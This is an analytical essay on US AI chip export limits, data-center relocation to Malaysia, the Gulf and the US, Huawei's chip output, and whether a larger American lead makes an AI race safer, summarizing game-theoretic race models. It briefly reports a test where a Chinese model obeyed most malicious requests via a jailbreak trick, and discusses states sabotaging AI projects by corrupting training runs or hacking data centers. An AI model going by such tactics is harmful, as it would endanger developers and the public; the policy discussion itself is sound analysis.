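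The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped only two of the ten countries, India and the United Arab Emirates. A large American cloud company could still have built in the other eight without a cap, including three of the top five. Such a company would most likely respond to a cap by building elsewhere, but this becomes less likely once construction has begun, because a new site takes another two years of work.

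Other buyers can't move easily. An Indian university wants its chips in India, and some countries' privacy laws require companies to process certain data within the country. A local cloud company may have no land, permits or customers anywhere else. These buyers would have to find another supplier or do without, so a cap would probably reduce local ownership of AI compute more than it reduced the biggest American companies' compute.

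#### Whether the United States has room

Relocation to the United States also depends on electricity supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits for a grid connection of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the traditional center of the industry, and one to three years nationwide. Buyers of large transformers wait more than two years on average. Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity with gas turbines, which cuts the estimated time to first operation from 30 months to 18. But turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

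Opposition to new data centers is also growing. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block them, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the broadest proposals to fail, but warn that developers have moved fast partly by choosing friendly states, some of which are becoming less friendly.

A cap abroad would add to this congestion. If it sent enough projects back to the United States to lengthen the queue there by a year, Finland and Canada would become better choices than Texas. Companies could still build in Finland and Canada under a cap, because both are close allies. But the AI Diffusion Rule's retention requirement meant an American company had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States, so a slow American grid would eventually have limited its growth abroad as well as at home.

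### What happened in Malaysia

Malaysia's data center industry grew partly because of a limit in Singapore. Singapore paused approvals for large data centers between 2019 and 2022, and investors turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, according to AMRO, an organization that monitors Asian economies. Johor now has about 80 percent of Malaysia's operating capacity. Companies could move there easily because costs were lower and they could still use Singapore's undersea cables. Singapore restricted buildings, not chips, so a company could install the same equipment a few kilometers away. A chip cap covering the whole region would have prevented this.

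Malaysia had about 1,025 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, and the property company JLL expected roughly 2,100 by the end of 2026, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. Ong (2026), in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, reported that JLL counted a further 3,500 megawatts of projects for later years. These figures cover all data centers, not only those with AI chips.

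Estimates from early 2025 were too high or too vague to be very useful. Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024. That is about 50% more than the whole country had in operation a year later, so the figure probably included unfinished buildings. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts over a few years. If JLL is right, the country will have two gigawatts in total nearly two years into that period, and would pass three only by building much of what is still planned.

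Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite images to track a campus in Johor run by the data center company DayOne.

| Date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 50 megawatts | 34,000 |
| January 2026 | 240 megawatts | 282,000 |
| October 2026 | 473 megawatts | 584,000 |

Epoch AI inferred the October figure from the state of the buildings in April, so it is less certain than the others. The AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers a combined 49,900 H100s over three years. The January figure is more than five times that cap, and the October figure is almost 12 times. BIS never enforced the cap, so this growth suggests how much demand it would have blocked, but does not show where that demand would have gone.

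Phillips-Robins and colleagues left Malaysia out of their model, but the Nusajaya campus allows a rough comparison. DayOne began clearing land there in June 2023 and had two buildings running by the end of 2024, at most 19 months later, which is faster than the average in any of the ten countries they modeled. A company that had to build in the United States instead would finish around five months later. The delay would cost it about $300 million per 100 megawatts, or 3 percent of the project's value, and few companies would abandon a profitable data center over that.

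#### Oracle and ByteDance

Oracle and ByteDance do business together in Johor, but under a limit they would have faced different choices from each other. MHI Spectra's *Powering Southeast Asia’s data center boom* says a multibillion-dollar deal between them reportedly helped drive the state's growth. ByteDance also set aside $350 million for data center construction in the region, according to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

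Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. If it had spent all of that on AI data centers at Nusajaya's average cost, it would have gotten about 212,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit would have allowed that many in Malaysia only if Oracle had about three million worldwide, more than a sixth of all the AI compute that Stanford HAI counted. Oracle would almost certainly have had to build much of this capacity elsewhere, which it could have done because it has data centers in many countries.

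Under a country cap, ByteDance could still have rented the same chips from Oracle in Finland. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies in Finland too, so without a license ByteDance would have to rent smaller amounts, rent in the United States, use chips in China or manage with less computing power. A limit on users is therefore more likely than a limit on one country to actually reduce the computing power a user has.

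Data centers in Johor that lose Chinese customers would probably find others, because only 0.7 percent of the rentable space there was vacant in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). The same article reports a pipeline of 8,542 megawatts for Johor and warns that the grid and water supply are under strain. In October the government also approved a rule that data centers must get at least 30 percent of their power from renewable sources, according to Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market*. Even if the whole country added 1,000 megawatts a year, Johor's pipeline would take more than eight years to build. Developers will cancel some of these projects whatever the United States does, and opponents of chip limits may wrongly blame the limits for those cancellations.

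### How many chips China can make

Huawei is the obvious alternative for a buyer who can't get Nvidia chips, since it designs about 80 percent of the AI compute that China produces. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because each chip is weaker than Nvidia's, that equals only 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will produce about 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the edges of Epoch AI's range.

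The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4 percent for 2026, though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips. It expected the figure to fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production to four million, because Nvidia is increasing its output of computing power faster.

Epoch AI's total includes only 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, while American officials reportedly expected a few million when they defended H200 sales to China. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

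#### The shortage of memory

Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked together and placed beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from foreign suppliers before American controls on this memory took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Chinese factories are only beginning to make their own.

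| Ascend model | Source of its memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | A slower type of memory that Chinese factories can probably supply | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that source alone, it would make only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. To reach about 11 percent, Huawei would need ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic memory, and the smuggled memory would be worth more than $40 billion.

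Making the processors is also slow. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, would soon have enough capacity. But according to Tom's Hardware, SMIC still gets far fewer good processors from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology. A foreign customer might therefore wait most of a year for a new order, even if Huawei accepted it immediately.

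#### Customers at home

Chinese buyers already want more chips than Huawei can supply. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing a component shortage, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

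While this shortage lasts, backfilling orders from Cairo or Kuala Lumpur with Ascend chips would give Huawei income, foreign users and influence, but leave less computing power for developers in China. Such exports should therefore worry people concerned about Huawei's market share more than people concerned about the capability of Chinese AI.

### Huawei's foreign customers

Huawei has offered chips abroad more often than it is known to have delivered them. In August 2026 it bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for data centers for the Egyptian government, and the State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). If the sale went ahead, it would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centers, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia,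 according to *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (Pixel Magazine, 2026).

The order would be small. An Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 2,008 of them equal at most about 1,000 H100s. A single Egyptian buyer could have imported more than that from Nvidia under the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, so a cap like that rule's would not have forced Egypt to turn to Huawei for this project.

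Malaysia is considering a larger purchase. In September its government was weighing Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million project to give the country more control over national data, but had not announced a supplier, according to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. American officials had warned in 2025 against buying this hardware. The purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*.

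Epoch AI guesses that a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000. At that price, the entire budget would buy Malaysia about 25,000 chips. The Nusajaya campus has more than 20 times as much computing power as that many chips. Malaysia could still import Nvidia chips without a license in September, so its interest in Huawei can't have been a response to a cap, though officials may have wanted a second supplier in case the United States imposed one later.

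Huawei can also sell computing power abroad without exporting the chips. On November 30 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A company in Brazil could then rent chips in a Chinese data center, just as Chinese developers rent American chips in Malaysia. In June, Huawei was considering placing Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

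### When backfill would become a real option

China could already fill a small country's orders if Beijing decided it was worth making Chinese customers wait. Five percent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the old cap for one country. But Huawei could not replace Nvidia in a country like Malaysia, because matching the computing power at Nusajaya alone would take about two-thirds of its production for the year.

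This could change around 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If it exported a tenth of that, it could fill two or three sites the size of Nusajaya. Nvidia will make far more by then, but a country under a cap would care more about whether Huawei could deliver its order than about Huawei's market share.

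Buyers also need chips that can handle their workload. Huawei engineers tried to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier and often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Judged on memory speed, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 950DT at $20,000 may offer about the same value for money as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. Huawei is therefore likely to win customers who want to run open models long before it wins any who want to train frontier models.

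The price of Ascend chips in China should give an early warning that Huawei can supply foreign buyers. A falling price and shorter delivery times would mean it has chips to spare. A 60 percent price rise is a sign that Huawei has none to spare yet.

### Data centers within range of Iran

A data center project that moves to another country can end up somewhere more dangerous. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Iranian military publicly threatened other AI sites, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials, and some developers changed their rules for on-site work.

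Phillips-Robins and colleagues used scenarios to test how much the war might reduce the Emirates' advantage. They stress that good data are scarce and that the scenarios are illustrations.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of building cost | Value compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
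| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth. The scenario's insurance figures may be too low. After the fighting began, one estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at 5 percent of the amount covered, and insurers also reduced how much they would insure. At Nusajaya's average cost, a 100-megawatt data center would be about $3.8 billion, so full cover at 5 percent would cost $190 million a year, compared with $38 million in the scenario. Prices may fall again, and an owner may insure only part of the site, but a few years at 5 percent would cost more than a year's delay.

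Construction in Abu Dhabi continued despite this, and G42 finished its first two buildings by December. Still, the Emirates was the fastest of the ten countries in the model for a company that couldn't build in Malaysia in 2025, and a company that went there might have had its chips within range of Iranian drones a year later. A limit on Southeast Asia that left the Gulf open would encourage such moves. The AI Diffusion Rule capped both regions, so it would have sent more projects to places like Texas and Finland. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor spreading data centers across many allied countries, partly because an attack on one site would then destroy a smaller share of the total.

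### Telling displacement from reduction

To find out whether a limit has reduced computing power or only moved it, researchers would have to track companies as well as countries. If Oracle installed 100,000 fewer chips in Malaysia than it had planned before the limit, and 100,000 more in Texas than it had planned, the project has moved. Researchers would need those earlier plans because Oracle was already going to build in Texas.

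They would also need a realistic estimate of what Malaysia would have built without the November rule. The 1,500 megawatts that JLL counted as under construction in Johor in 2026 are a better baseline than the state's pipeline of 8,542 megawatts, much of which may never get power or water. If those data centers open late or stand half empty after the rule, while similar projects in India stay on schedule, the rule is a likely cause.

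Egypt and Malaysia were both considering Huawei before November 2026, so a few orders for its Ascend chips from Southeast Asia in 2027 would be weak evidence that buyers are replacing restricted American chips with Huawei's. A sharp rise in orders from countries that need American licenses, without a similar rise from countries that don't, would be much better evidence.

The total computing power Chinese developers can rent is a better measure of how limits affect them than the number of contracts they lose. SemiAnalysis's figure of $12.58 billion includes both delayed and canceled business, and a delayed contract may need only a license or a new location to go ahead. A developer that replaced one large contract in Johor with many small rentals elsewhere would lose little computing power.

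## Does a larger lead make an AI race safer?

A chip limit that works would slow Chinese developers and widen the American lead, which some people expect to make AI development safer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead eases the pressure and leaves room for real oversight. They want democracies to stay ahead, but they don't think democracies need a monopoly on AI or that the world as a whole should build faster.

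Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that companies in a close race may release models without prudent testing, and that governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also argues that US negotiations with China about safety would be most productive if the United States were far ahead.

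Anthropic also says that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American developers lead, but they don't show that a longer lead would make them more careful.

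### Spending the lead

To use a lead for safety, the leader has to give some of it up. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead and both sides improve at the same pace. Pausing for four months to test its models would reduce its lead to eight months, and pausing for a year would eliminate it.

The argument therefore depends on the leader choosing safety over the other uses of a lead. Anthropic also wants the lead to protect American military power and to let democracies set the rules for AI, and both goals are reasons not to give up any of it by slowing down. An official who thinks the United States must always be 12 months ahead would not accept a pause that cut the lead below that.

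The value of a lead also depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that armies and economies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. If AI takes another ten years to affect national power, a lead in 2028 matters less, and the risk that chip controls will push China to build its own supply chain matters more.

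### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out the lead argument mathematically. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

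*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 1.5, a Chinese team has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. The Chinese team gets nothing from an American success, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. Its score would then be 1.2. To stay ahead, the American team can afford a safety level of at most

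1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3.

The American team wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If a chip limit lowered the Chinese team's capability to 0.7, the American team could raise its safety to 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall to 20 percent. If the capability gap were 1 or more, the American team could take every precaution and still win.

For other levels of enmity, the leader's safety is

*s* = gap ÷ *e*,

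up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity therefore helps as much as doubling the gap. A chip limit that doubled the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave safety at 0.6, exactly where it started.

#### More teams, wider spreads and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means a wider spread in skill, so a team gains less by skipping precautions. For *n* teams that know everyone's capability, and µ at least as large as *e*, the risk is

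1 − µ ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

With two teams, a spread of 2 and enmity of 1, this comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42 percent. The table gives the results of their formulas for this case and three variations.

| Teams, spread and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, spread 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
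| Five teams, spread 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, spread 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, spread 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two. That gap averages µ ÷ (*n* + 1), where µ is the spread in capability and *n* is the number of teams. At a spread of 2, the average gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. But extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and the spread is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At a spread of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

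Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities adds to the danger. In the first example, two teams without this information take full precautions, because cutting them would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it has a close competitor has a stronger reason to cut precautions.

### What the model implies for caps

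A country cap would mostly hold back teams that were never close to winning. When everyone's capability is known, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so keeping Poland or Brazil from building a large cluster changes nothing. A limit on Chinese developers could matter much more, but only if the second-best team is Chinese.

The leading AI developer's closest rival may well be American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another whatever happens to China's chip supply. If two of them are nearly level, pushing China a year further back gives neither any extra time for safety. The US government could use a national lead for safety by making all its developers slow down together, but a chip cap doesn't do that. It also doesn't reduce the number of American competitors, which may matter in itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by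 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

The model also leaves out much that a government would want to know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The model doesn't include theft, misuse or war. It treats enmity as fixed, although a country that loses access to chips may become more hostile. It also assumes the race ends, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest that neither side wins for good. The model's percentages are useful for comparing situations but aren't forecasts.

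#### A race in which teams can respond

Each team in that model chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where the fastest a firm can improve its AI is 1. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

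Whether the firms hold back depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a single hazard rate. When the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − *g*)α, it no longer makes sense for both to race forever. Between these values, the firms can sustain either a safe pace or a permanent race. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

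In an example with a hazard rate of 0.9, one firm has a small lead and its AI is exactly as advanced as safety knowledge allows. If it expects its rival to catch up and then keep to a safe pace, it slows down. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, a difference of only 1.5 percent. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do as well as on the size of its lead. If safety knowledge is far enough behind, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would cooperate, because it would lose too much by waiting.

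Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. When firms can hide new models for longer, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds, so a safe pace is harder to sustain. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to each other and use information to catch cheating, while teams in the older one choose only once and use it to decide how much risk to take. Real developers make new choices every few months, so the newer result is the better guide for them. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

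### Why a lead could invite sabotage

In both models, a team that is behind can respond only by going faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a country can also attack the leader's project. If the United States came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, China would expect the Americans either to lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or to keep control and be able to dominate China. Either outcome would give China a reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

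To interfere with the leader's AI project, China could spy on the developers, quietly corrupt a training run, or hack a data center's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader couldn't prevent all this, because data centers above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles and building them underground would take three to five times as long. They call the standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter any country from trying to dominate the others.

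According to one paper, superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants could put the follower at such a disadvantage. A wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety, but it also gives the follower less hope of catching up and more reason to attack.

The historical evidence on sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage Iran's nuclear program, and note that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An attacker would also have to know which project was dangerous and when to strike. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the largest data centers, so destroying one of them might only delay its owner. An attack on a site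 in Texas could start a war between nuclear powers, so untraceable sabotage is more plausible than a missile strike.

#### Why Hendrycks and colleagues still want chip controls

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Threats of retaliation may restrain China but are unlikely to restrain a terrorist group, so it is safer to keep such groups from getting the chips. Deterrence also works better when only a few governments, all of which understand the danger, can build the most powerful AI.

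Hendrycks and colleagues would require a license that names each buyer, notice of every resale, more inspections, and cameras that show whether the chips are still in place. Chips could also be designed to stop working if someone moved them to a forbidden country. They hope China would guard its own chips in the same way, just as Russia accepted American help in securing Soviet nuclear material.

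This is mainly a system for tracking chips, and it doesn't need a ceiling for each country. A Polish company with good records could buy as many chips as it wanted. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop smuggling into China, which would widen the gap between the superpowers. A government that followed their advice would still have to decide how many chips China could buy legally, and how far behind China could fall before the gap became dangerous.

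### Chips and an attack on Taiwan

The most serious form of sabotage could be an attack on Taiwan and its chip factories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China the lead. They report that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10 percent or more.

Denying chips to China could make an attack on Taiwan more tempting. China would have less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped, because it already couldn't buy their best chips. A shutdown would also end most of Nvidia's production, while Huawei's Chinese supplier could keep going. Chinese leaders who expected to fall further behind might also prefer to act early.

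Denial may also make an attack less likely, or make little difference. China would gain few chips by capturing the factories, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and software that other countries would stop supplying. Weaker AI might also make Chinese commanders less confident of winning. Chinese companies buy many other products that contain Taiwanese chips, so a war would still be very costly for China. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before AI chips existed, so access to chips is not its only motive for an attack.

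An attack also wouldn't erase the American lead quickly. The United States has roughly 12.3 million H100-equivalents installed and China has about 1.7 million. At Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, China would need

(12.3 − 1.7) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 12 years

to catch up if American supply stopped completely. The real time would probably be shorter, because Huawei plans to grow and old chips wear out. But Chinese leaders couldn't count on an AI advantage during the war itself.

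On balance, denying China chips probably makes an attack on Taiwan slightly more attractive because China would have less to lose, but this effect is likely small compared with the military and political risks of an invasion. Selling chips to China is an unreliable remedy, since Beijing refused most of the H200s it could have had. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building chip factories outside Taiwan, which would reduce what China could gain by stopping production there. Some Taiwanese fear that this would also give the United States less reason to defend the island.

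### How the leaders used their lead in 2026

Anthropic used its lead for safety in April 2026, when it gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a competitor had already released a similar model, holding this one back would have protected far fewer people.

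The United States also used the lead to gain an advantage over its rivals. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. In the same month, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable. The government may have had good security reasons for both decisions, but Chinese officials would see a country using its lead against others.

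In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car without a brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading developers had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favor of pacing development (Fudenberg and Koh). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

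These are mostly requests for everyone to slow down together. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic's proposal had strict limitations and called for coordination among the leading laboratories. A company that felt safe enough in its lead could pause alone, so the requests suggest that the developers don't feel safe enough, either because the American lead over China is only a few months or because their closest competitors are American. A longer lead over China would help with only the first problem.

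The government has done less to slow development. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Audits can catch unsafe work, but they don't require anyone to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. They do so despite the large American lead in compute. Supporters of a larger lead can answer that a few months is too little to change anyone's behavior, but they haven't said how large a lead would be enough.

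### Evidence that could decide the matter

Developers' own records would be the best test of whether a larger lead improves safety. Outside evaluators could compare each company's lead over its nearest competitor with how long it tested a model before release and how much compute it spent on safety research at the time. If companies six months ahead tested no longer than companies one month ahead, that would seriously weaken the argument that a lead improves safety. The evaluators would have to compare models of similar danger, because a more capable model may need longer testing regardless of its developer's lead. They should also check whether companies bring releases forward in response to Chinese models or only to American ones.

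Governments and companies could make the argument easier to test by stating in advance what they would do with a lead of a given size. A developer might promise, for example, to spend three months of any six-month lead on testing. Breaking such a promise would be strong evidence that developers use a larger lead mainly to get further ahead.

Evidence about sabotage will be harder to get, because both victims and attackers have reasons to keep quiet. American agencies could compare attacks on AI developers before and after the chip rules of November 2026. Attempts to corrupt training or damage equipment would be better evidence than theft, since spies would want to steal a leading model even if the gap were small.

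China's behavior in AI talks with the United States is another test of these views. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. If Anthropic is right, China will become more willing to accept such measures as it falls further behind. If China instead left the talks and prepared to attack data centers, the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues would look more accurate.
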